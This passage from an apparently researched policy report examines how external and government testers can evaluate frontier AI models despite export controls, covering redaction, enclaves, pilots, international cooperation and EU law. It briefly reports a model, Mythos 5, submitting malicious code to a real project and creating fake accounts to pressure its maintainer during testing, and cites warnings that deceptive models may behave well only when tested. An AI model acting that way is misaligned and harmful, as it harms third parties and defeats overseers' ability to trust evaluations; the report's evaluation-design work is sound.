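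Security clearances may be required next. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering requiring them for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and that it also wanted the first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether either would be a formal requirement or who would enforce it. A clearance rule would exclude most foreign staff unless they got an exemption.

Classification would come last, and one of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might then be forbidden to read their own work. Mathematics has no equivalent of Restricted Data, so a company's independent discovery isn't automatically secret. But the government can classify work that a company does for it under contract. Depending on the arrangement, a research team that coordinates with the NSA could therefore make later results easier to classify.

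Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks governments should decide whether to withhold dangerous discoveries separately from whether to slow research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports withholding such discoveries while people assess and fix the problem. It opposes slowing research because cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open attempts to break it, and because other countries will make similar discoveries anyway. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

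Goldwasser's own article shows why open review is useful. Anthropic had published separate research on post-quantum cryptography on 30 November, so she could explain that the proposed attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use today. But she could only repeat the authorities' assessment of the private findings.

In practice, restricting disclosure also slows research, because fewer people can correct a discovery or build on it when only a few cleared people can see it. There is also a reasonable case for a temporary pause in research, since a result that nobody has worked out can't be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal this result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

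In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a pause may be worth it if the danger is great enough. He estimates that it would gain between a few months and a year or two, but would leave open what will break and when. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends largely on how far behind competitors are. Mowshowitz puts China about 12 months behind, while the Reuters story mentions estimates of only 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to replace their own encryption by mid-2027, so a 90-day lead would run out before they finished.

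## Letting reviewers examine material without sending it to them

When a reviewer can't lawfully receive a file, a developer may still be able to let them check the work behind it. The developer can send a redacted copy, let the reviewer read on site, or give them logged remote access. It can also have a permitted team run the reviewer's test, or run approved code in a secure enclave, a protected computer that hides its contents even from its operator.

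Most of these arrangements were designed to prevent copying, but export law applies to what people learn. If the British expert in San Francisco, who has no green card, reads a controlled question on a locked laptop and leaves without a copy, the company has still made a deemed export. If that export needs a licence, the company can avoid the requirement only by keeping the controlled part from the expert.

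### A redacted copy

Redaction is the cheapest arrangement and can remove the need for a licence, because the expert never sees the controlled technology. Of the company's 200 biology questions, 25 contained listed technology and 5 may contain military data. A specialist could remove the pathogen's name, the genetic change and the quantities from those 30, and label each gap with the kind of detail removed. A second specialist should then try to work out the missing details, because a question that still names the host animal and the laboratory technique may give the pathogen away. The company should put the redacted questions in a new file, because drawing a black box over text in a PDF can leave the text underneath.

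The expert can now judge whether the questions are clear and what knowledge they test, but not whether the science is right or whether a web search would answer them. The expert also depends on what the company chooses to cut, which can affect the verdict. For instance, METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that the public version of a risk report left out. Labeling each cut "export control", "contract" or "company decision" would help the expert see which ones the company could reverse.

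Redacting internal records has a similar drawback. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that restricted access can limit auditors to judging what a policy is meant to do, rather than whether it works. For example, a redacted incident log might show that staff must report every failure within a day without showing that they usually take a week.

### Supervised reading on site

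A reviewer reading on site normally leaves their phone outside and uses a company computer with no internet connection. Staff check the notes before the reviewer leaves. On-site reading suits long documents whose meaning depends on context. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving auditors incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, which would be hard to redact without making them useless.

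Being on site also lets reviewers question the people who did the work. In Tech Policy Press's *AI systems are getting more powerful*, someone who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort in 2023 regrets its "placement", because its evaluation teams needed to work inside and alongside the leading laboratories but had neither the money nor the access to do so.

A reviewer can still memorize a short protocol and write it down afterwards. The larger scientific problem is that the company decides what material is available and how long the visit lasts. Someone who reads 100 transcripts a day would need ten days to read 1,000, so a two-day visit covers only a sample. The reviewer should choose that sample, ideally at random from a complete list.

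On-site reading removes a legal obstacle only when that obstacle is the reviewer's location. A US citizen who works in London can fly to San Francisco and read the 25 listed questions without causing an export, though taking detailed notes back to London could be one. The same trip would not help the British expert, whose obstacle is nationality. Foreign reviewers are more likely to benefit from visiting a site in Berlin or London, where the rules depend mainly on where technology goes, as long as they are careful about their notes.

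Personal data works in a similar way. A reviewer from Boston may avoid a data transfer by reading European users' chats in Dublin and taking home no information about identifiable people.

### Logged access over a network

The developer can instead give the reviewer an account that works only from an agreed location, shows documents without allowing downloads, or lets the reviewer query the model. The developer records everything the reviewer does and can close the account. The reviewer can work for weeks and follow up on an odd answer within seconds, which is hard to do on a short visit.

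Logs help trace a leak, but they can't stop someone from photographing a screen. They also create a risk for the evaluator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that prompts sent through an API reach the model's owner in readable form. The owner may promise not to keep them, but a mistake could still put them in a later model's training data.

Even if nothing leaks, reviewers who see only a model's answers may be misled. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that can detect testing could appear harmless during the test and behave differently after release. It argues that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

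An API user also can't easily tell whether the model they tested is the one the developer later releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes giving auditors API access to a near-final model at least a week before release, but acknowledges that confirming the released model is the same one is difficult. A week is short for serious testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable.

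Blocking downloads doesn't prevent an export, so a permitted specialist may have to check each answer before the expert sees it. At five minutes per answer, one specialist could check about 90 in a working day. That is fast enough for careful questioning but not for an automated test with 10,000 prompts.

### What encryption does under the EAR

Under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending or storing technology abroad isn't an export if the company meets all the conditions that BIS sets out:

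- The technology is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successor, with proper key management, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

The company can therefore keep its 25 listed questions on a server in Dublin. The cloud provider's Irish engineers may handle the encrypted file, because being able to access it in that form isn't a release. But if the provider also holds the key, the company can't rely on the provision, because a third party can then decrypt the file. Data that only passes through a country over the internet doesn't count as stored there.

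The provision could also help the US citizen in London, who isn't a foreign person and could probably receive and open the encrypted questions without an export. The British expert would still need whatever permission an ordinary copy requires, because the technology is released when they read it. Sending them the password separately doesn't help, because if the company knows that the password will lead to an unauthorised release, it needs the same permission to send the password as to send the questions.

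The ITAR have a similar provision with their own conditions, so the company should check those separately for the 5 military questions. Under either set of rules, encryption solves the problem of where to keep a file, but it doesn't change who may read it.

The EAR provision applies less clearly to an enclave abroad. An enclave has to decrypt the questions in its memory to use them, and section 734.18 covers "sending, taking, or storing" but doesn't mention running a program. The company could argue that the questions never leave its control because no person can see them. Putting the enclave in the United States would be safer, because only the results would leave the country.

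### How a secure enclave works

Suppose an evaluator in London has 200 secret questions and the California company has a secret model. Normally, either the evaluator has to send the questions to the company or the company has to send the model's weights to the evaluator. An enclave lets them run the test together without either seeing the other's material.

1. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the machine off but gets no other special power over it.
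2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides compare this with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to use.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a fake version of its material, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
4. Each side uploads its real material in encrypted form, and reads and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should get it, and shuts down.

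The fingerprint is reliable because the chip signs it with a secret key from the factory, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. The chip also encrypts its working memory with a temporary key, so the cloud provider can't read the questions by inspecting the machine. According to Trask and colleagues, the provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break this protection, as long as the software is sound.

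A company may not want to show the evaluator exactly how its model runs, which makes its code harder to approve, because hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. *Double Blind Evals* describes a compromise in which the company may hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

### The pilot with UK AISI and Anthropic

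*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot of this idea that OpenMined ran with UK AISI and Anthropic. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, open-source software for this purpose. Neither side used confidential material in the pilot. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for UK AISI's confidential questions.

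A researcher wrote the test code using fake versions of both. The two organisations then approved the code, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it and returned the result to the researcher. With everyone on a call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what the computer should do.

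Five rows are too few to measure anything about a model, so the pilot tested only the procedure. The procedure worked, but the outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. According to the pilot's report, the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster of enclaves might also leak information about the model.

### The Cambridge prototype

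Schnabl, Hugenroth and two colleagues at the University of Cambridge built an enclave audit that also produces a public record (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The enclave signs a statement linking a particular model and test to a score. Users can later check that they are talking to the model that got that score, which would largely solve the problem of a developer releasing a different model from the one it submitted.

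They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small version of Meta's Llama-3.1. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they had to compress the model. The compressed model got 51.4% right on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model got 58.9% on a GPU. An evaluator should ask whether a company compressed its model to fit the enclave, because compression could lower the model's score on a weapons test and make it look safer than it is.

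The enclave was also slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave.) Most of the enclave's cost came from running without a GPU. Newer enclaves include one, and *Double Blind Evals* puts their computing overhead at less than 5%.

### The Google pilot

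The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in an enclave. The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's own cloud.

One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched that January. It used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

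According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. Outsiders can learn from the technical report that the method worked, but it gives no scores, so they can't tell from it how safe the model is.

The report is open about three weaknesses:

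- Google couldn't run the model using only open-source functions, so nobody outside the company could inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, because Google's private signing keys go into each version.
- Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

Google was therefore the developer under test, the cloud provider and part of the checking process, although an enclave is meant to avoid relying on one party. The pilot was still a real improvement on an API, where a careless engineer can leave prompts in an ordinary log. To read the prompts in the pilot, Google would probably have had to defeat its own security deliberately. A stronger test would use another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

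Enclaves also have ordinary bugs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in a system meant to process users' messages without letting Meta read them. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking its fingerprint, so a dishonest employee could have added malicious code without changing the fingerprint. Evaluators whose test questions are dangerous should therefore ask for a security audit of the whole system before they upload anything.

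Demand for such systems will probably grow. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits and publish summaries. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. A state audit requirement doesn't remove the need for a federal export licence, so developers may have to arrange an audit and obtain a licence.

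### What comes out of the enclave

An enclave hides the material from the other side, but whoever receives the results can read them. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's responses themselves. If the evaluator in London did the same with its biology questions, it might receive controlled technology from California. The company couldn't check the answers first, because the enclave would hide them from the company too. An enclave can therefore make the export problem harder than an ordinary API does.

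The two sides could avoid this by having approved code grade the answers inside the enclave and return only a total, such as 140 out of 200. They should also restrict the form of the result, because code that returns a separate number for each question, to ten decimal places, could hide a lot of text in the digits. With only a total, the evaluator can't read a surprising answer or notice that the automated grader has misgraded it.

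The same approach suits personal data. A laboratory in Dublin could keep users' chats in an enclave there and send the Boston reviewer only error rates. This works only if the reviewer doesn't need to read individual chats.

An order like the June 2026 order might apply even to a test run in an enclave, so a developer that faces one should ask BIS whether the order covers a foreign evaluator's test in a US enclave.

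### Having a permitted team run the test

The remaining option is for the London expert to design the test and for people who may lawfully see the material to run it. The team could be a US nonprofit whose staff are all US citizens. It could include the company's own employees, though the result would then be less independent.

Before the team sees any results, the expert should write down the method, including how to choose the sample, how to grade each answer and what to report. The team then runs the test, and an export specialist checks the report before it goes to the expert. A report that contains only scores will usually fall outside the EAR. If the expert's instructions contain listed technology, they need a separate check under British law.

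Suppose the expert doubts the company's claim that its model answered 140 of the 200 questions correctly. Two American biologists regrade 50 randomly chosen answers and agree with the company on 45. The true rate of agreement is probably between 80% and 95%, which suggests that the company's grading was broadly sound. But the expert still can't tell whether the five disagreements were trivial or involved the most dangerous pathogens, so they should ask in advance for the disagreements to be sorted by severity.

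Checking whether the biologists graded carefully is harder. The expert could write ten harmless answers, put a known mistake in each and have someone mix them into the batch. If the biologists found only four of the mistakes, the expert would have good reason to doubt the rest of their grading. The expert could also ask a second team to regrade some of the answers independently.

This arrangement works for almost any material, including classified results if the team has clearance. Its main weakness is that the expert can't follow a hunch. A good reviewer often notices something the method doesn't cover, such as a wrong answer that would lead a competent biologist to the right one. The team can report such cases only if its members are expert enough to recognise them.

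### Choosing an arrangement

A company can combine arrangements. It could send the London expert the 170 unlisted questions in full and the other 30 with the legally restricted parts removed, and have a US team test those parts. The expert would then see most of the evaluation directly and rely on others only for the rest.

The table applies to reviewers who lack the permission they would need to receive the restricted material directly. Sanctions need a separate check in every case.

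| Material | Least restrictive arrangement that may fit | Scientific cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scores without technical detail | Send them | The reviewer can check the arithmetic but not the grading |
| Biology questions under the EAR | Redacted copy, with a permitted team testing the removed parts | The reviewer can't judge the most dangerous questions |
| Transcripts with controlled answers | Redacted copy, with a permitted team regrading a random sample | The reviewer can't follow up odd answers |
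| Technical data under the ITAR | Permitted team that reports only scores | The reviewer relies on the team's skill and honesty |
| Unrepaired software flaws | Permitted team that repeats the attack on a private copy | The reviewer can't judge how original or difficult the attack was |
| User conversations | Redacted sample, or an enclave in the country that holds them | Redaction removes context, and totals hide unusual cases |
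| Unreleased model, harmless topics | Logged network access, unless a government order forbids it | The reviewer sees only answers, and the model may recognise the test |
| Unreleased model, weapons topics | Logged access with each answer checked first, or a US enclave that returns totals | Checking is slow, and totals hide grading mistakes |
| Evaluator's own secret questions | Enclave | Errors in the test are harder to find, and large models may not fit |
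| Model weights, for retraining tests | US enclave that runs approved code and returns totals | The reviewer can't improvise or inspect the retrained model freely |
| Classified annex | Cleared team and an unclassified summary | Outsiders have to take most of the result on trust |

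## Arranging reviews by government testers in several countries

A private reviewer in London needs the developer's cooperation and, for some material, a US licence. When the reviewer is UK AISI, the US government may also want its own testers to go first. This happened in September 2026, reportedly through a request to the developers. Nobody could have predicted it from the control lists and published licence requirements alone.

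### UK AISI's access in 2026

The evidence for each event comes from different people, some of them unnamed:

| Date | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| July | UK AISI tested Mythos 5 | UK AISI |
| August or September | UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release | The UK Cabinet Office |
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI | UK AISI's director, who acknowledged the lack of access |
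| 24 September | Politico reported a White House request to put US testing first | An unnamed US official and an unnamed British one |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reported that the US had reversed the request | A UK minister, the next day |

The June export order had cut off the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) access to Mythos 5, but the institute was testing the model again by July. During those tests, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines why, and Anthropic published its own analysis. Readers can compare the two analyses, which they couldn't have done if only the developer had tested the model.

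Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, like Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before them. UK AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the safeguards would block some of the answers that a weapons or hacking test is meant to draw out. This makes Fable 5.1 a poor substitute for Mythos 5.1 in those tests.

ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. It cites the Financial Times as saying that Anthropic had given access to similar US organisations, and that British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies. That was the officials' interpretation, as Anthropic had not explained its decision. The Cabinet Office responded by pointing to the test of GPT-6 Astra.

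Three weeks later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Its announcement of Mythos 5.1 had also mentioned working with the US government to extend access to international partners. The request is therefore the most likely reason for leaving out UK AISI, though neither company has confirmed it.

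Besides the security of American systems, the US official gave Politico another reason for the policy: "they're American companies". The official also said the White House had followed the policy with every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US testers had already finished testing the model.

It is also unclear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. By the time the story ran, UK AISI had lost the chance to test those models before release. Other accounts refer only to "new" models.

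On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). When Bloomberg asked whether this would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

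A minister's general assurance doesn't prove that the institute received any particular model released since then. A developer's statement that "we shared the model with UK AISI" could mean three weeks with an unrestricted version or an afternoon with the public one. Anyone relying on a British test should therefore check the model's safety report and UK AISI's publications for the dates of access, the version tested and whether its safeguards were on.

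### Why it matters that this was a request

OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request and given UK AISI access, as long as it still checked whether the model's answers contained controlled technology. Because it was a request, UK AISI also had no licence to wait for and no formal decision to challenge.

Companies do comply with such requests. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and OpenAI planned a limited rollout. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman told employees the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because the administration had just used export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models.

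A report that omits UK AISI for this reason should state that the developer withheld the model at the US government's request. If it cites "export controls" instead, readers may think that a legal rule blocked access and that a licence could have permitted it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with cybersecurity. Under section 3, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". They can also choose to work with the government to select those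 partners.

The 30 days lead up to the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, though people often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a review could take a week. The order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence for new models.

The order can affect when UK AISI and other foreign testers get a model, even though it doesn't mention them. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners on 1 March and to the public on 15 March, and US testers can start on 30 January. UK AISI would have 44 days before the public release if it started on the same day as the US testers, but only 14 if it had to wait until the trusted partners got the model. That would be too short for a three-week test, even if the US review found nothing wrong.

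The delay would also affect subjects that the US review doesn't cover. A British biologist would have to wait to test the same model, even though the NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability.

Whether UK AISI can be a trusted partner is unclear. Early access under the order is meant to help secure critical infrastructure, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives infrastructure companies as its example of partners. A foreign testing institute doesn't fit that purpose very well. If UK AISI isn't a trusted partner, the order itself doesn't limit when the institute can receive the model, although the framework that implements the order might.

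A White House official told Axios that the administration had completed that framework by its August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The administration planned to show the details only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments qualified as partners. The companies at an August meeting had agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but its thresholds and list of partners were secret. On 13 October, a day after Narayan's announcement, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as an unanswered question.

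UK AISI may therefore depend on terms it can't read. If the confidentiality terms allow, a developer that has seen the framework should tell the institute whether there is a waiting period. Otherwise, the developer can at least give the institute a firm start date.

Accounts also differ on how voluntary the arrangement is. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early users, while the White House called participation voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The critics are right that companies have little practical freedom to refuse, since the Commerce Department could use its separate export powers against a company that did. But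 the legal difference still matters to a foreign tester, because a developer that refuses has broken no rule and the government would have to take a further step to block access.

According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review covers only closed models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, UK AISI can download them like anyone else, though it might not get the model before then.

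Foreign testers may also learn less from American results than they used to. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and the order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, claims that CAISI had produced more than 40 evaluations before the White House told it to stop publishing them in June. The Standing is a weak source with a clear opinion. If the account is right, other institutes have to repeat evaluations whose results they could once have read.

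### The international network of AI institutes

Government testers already have a forum for working together. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network, which doesn't include China, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

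The network has mostly avoided the legal problems of sharing restricted models by testing models that anyone could download. Before the first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A later exercise, led by Singapore, tested two open-weight models in ten languages:

- Cantonese
- English
- Farsi
- French
- Japanese
- Kiswahili
- Korean
- Malay
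- Mandarin Chinese
- Telugu

Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI grader judged the responses. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader did not always agree with the humans. A single institute would have struggled to discover this, because few institutes have staff who can judge answers in both Telugu and Kiswahili.

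If the participants spread 6,000 prompts evenly across ten languages and five categories, each language had about 120 prompts per category. If a model answered 80% of those acceptably, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The exercise could therefore detect a large weakness in one language but could not reliably rank languages that scored within a few points of each other.

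The participants exchanged prompts, translations, grading instructions and results. They didn't need access to a developer's secret model, and most of the prompts contained nothing close to a weapons protocol. A similar exercise on hazardous biology would need an export check on each question for each country. With 25 controlled questions and nine foreign members, that would be 225 checks, although many would have the same result.

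The American and British institutes have worked more closely with each other. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each ran its own tests, so they could compare findings without exchanging all their questions. On 40 public hacking challenges, the US institute found that o1 solved 18 (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best earlier model it tested. This difference could easily be due to chance.

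The US institute planned this cooperation under its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The August 2024 announcement, quoted in a news story on longform.social, said the institute would give both companies feedback "in close collaboration with" the British institute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government had renegotiated those agreements by May 2026, so the new terms may not include this cooperation.

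### The European Union's powers

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on the developer's consent. The EU has this power under its AI Act, but that doesn't solve every access problem.

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the export order took that access away days later.

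Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

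The Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, so the Commission would have a weak basis for demanding a model that a developer offers only to selected US organisations. Mythos 5.1 is a harder case because it shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1. If Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission could argue that its power covers the underlying model and ask to test it with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could reply that the version with fewer safeguards isn't on sale there. I know of no ruling that settles this.

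If the European Commission demanded access that a US Commerce Department export order prohibited, a developer could not comply with both. The developer could apply for an export licence, offer a test that returns only scores or, as a last resort, withdraw the model from Europe.

### Who may see what the Commission receives

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Experts the Commission hires to test a model have the same duty of confidentiality as Commission officials.

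Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. UK AISI and CAISI might not qualify even with such an agreement, because they test models but don't regulate them. A developer that wants the European and British testers to share information with each other should give both of them written consent instead of relying on Article 78.

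Even with that consent, the Commission would have to check the American re-export rules before sending controlled technology to London.

The EU also has nationality rules for its scientific panel, whose experts advise the Commission on general-purpose AI models and can alert it to serious risks. The panel has up to 60 members, and at least 80% must be nationals of countries in the EU or the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland. That leaves at most 12 places for everyone else, including British and American experts. Members must also be independent of AI developers, which excludes many of the people who know the models best.

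This rule has almost the opposite effect to American export law. At least 48 members of a full panel would be Europeans, and nearly all would be foreign persons under US law. A US developer that wanted the whole panel to read a controlled transcript would have to check each member. The Commission can avoid some of this checking by appointing a small team for an evaluation, because the experts it appoints under Article 92 don't all have to be panel members.

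### What an agreement has to settle

At the moment, developers set most of the terms themselves. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the standards for access as fragmented and ad hoc. Suppose the California company wants CAISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute to test its next model. These terms would prevent most of the disputes described so far:

| Issue | A workable term |
|---|---|
| Permitted recipients | Named staff and contractors at each institute, with a quick way to add someone |
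| Onward sharing | Only with the written consent of whoever supplied the material, who must answer within five working days |
| Licences | The company applies before testing starts, and each institute supplies the details it needs |
| Secrecy | The institutes agree in advance how to handle each other's markings and who can classify results |
| Order of testing | All three start together, or the later ones start after a fixed number of days |
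| Publication | Each institute may publish its conclusions after a 14-day check for secrets |
| Withdrawal | Written notice with a reason, and each institute keeps the results it may lawfully hold |

Permission worded as "UK AISI may have access" leaves unclear whether the institute can show a transcript to a contractor, such as a part-time outside biologist. The ITAR's provisions for regular employees may not cover that person.

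The receiving country's law may require a government tester to share material further. UK AISI is part of the British government, so anyone can send a freedom-of-information request for what it holds. British law has exemptions for confidential information, national security and international relations. The institute should agree to consult the company about such requests, but it can't promise to withhold material that the law requires it to release.

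Publication terms need a time limit and a list of permitted reasons for cuts. Without that list, the company could have embarrassing findings removed by calling them "sensitive". A better term would give the company 14 days to ask the institutes to remove controlled technology, personal data or details of an unrepaired flaw, and would let the institutes publish the rest. The institutes should also remain free to say publicly that they disagree with the company.

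The order of testing is hard to settle because a company's government may later ask it not to do what it promised. The parties could agree that if a government asks for a delay, the company will tell the other institutes how long the delay will be and, if it lawfully can, who asked for it. The company could also postpone its public release by the same number of days. In the March example, this would give UK AISI back the 30 days it lost. A company racing its competitors might refuse to postpone, in which case it should report that the British test was shorter than planned.

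A withdrawal term would have helped during the June order. If access ends halfway through a test, the institutes need to know whether they may keep their transcripts and publish partial results. They should state how much of the test they finished, because a result from the first 60 of 100 tasks could be misleading if the testers had left the hardest ones until last.

The Mythos 5 incident shows that an agreement should also cover accidents. It should name who stops the test, who informs the victim and who investigates. It should also allow each side to publish its own account, as UK AISI and Anthropic did.

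Governments often put these arrangements in a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not legally binding. Britain and the United States signed one on AI testing in April 2024, with plans for a joint test and staff exchanges. A memorandum can help institutes work together, but it can't oblige a private company to provide its model, so the institutes also need a contract with the company.

### Sharing methods and conclusions instead of material

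Institutes can avoid many of these terms by keeping their questions and transcripts in their own countries and sharing only their methods and findings. This is faster, and a short summary is much easier to clear for export.

| What the institutes share | What a partner can check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and transcripts | Whether the questions are sound and the grading is right | Licences, secrecy and the risk of leaks |
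| Methods and scores | Whether the two tests measured the same thing | Errors in the questions are hidden |
| Conclusions only | Whether the institutes agree | A disagreement is almost impossible to explain |

Institutes that share only their conclusions can appear to disagree about a model when they have just counted successes differently. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at each of a set of hacking tasks. CAISI gives the model one attempt per task and reports a success rate of 10%. UK AISI gives it ten independent attempts per task, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports a rate of about 65%. Sharing the number of attempts would explain the difference and is very unlikely to require a licence.

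The institutes should also share the tools they gave the model, the time limit, the model version, the state of its safeguards and the grading rules. A few details of the method may be sensitive. For example, a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards could help an attacker, so an institute might report using one without quoting it.

Each institute can write its own secret questions to a shared specification, such as 50 questions on planning a laboratory experiment. If two institutes' sets give similar results, that is stronger evidence than running one set twice, because the same faulty questions can't have caused both results. If the results differ, one set may be harder than the other.

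The institutes can test for this by first trying both sets on an open-weight model. If that model gets 60% on the American set and 40% on the British one, the American set is probably easier, and scores of 75% and 55% on the new secret model would conflict less than they seem to. The comparison is rough, because the new model may be especially good at the kind of question that one institute prefers.

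For most joint work, institutes should start by sharing methods and scores, and exchange material only when they can't explain a difference in scores. A disagreement over 5 of 50 questions would then require a licence check for only those 5. Exchanging all the material makes more sense when the test is new, because neither side yet knows whether the questions measure anything useful.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

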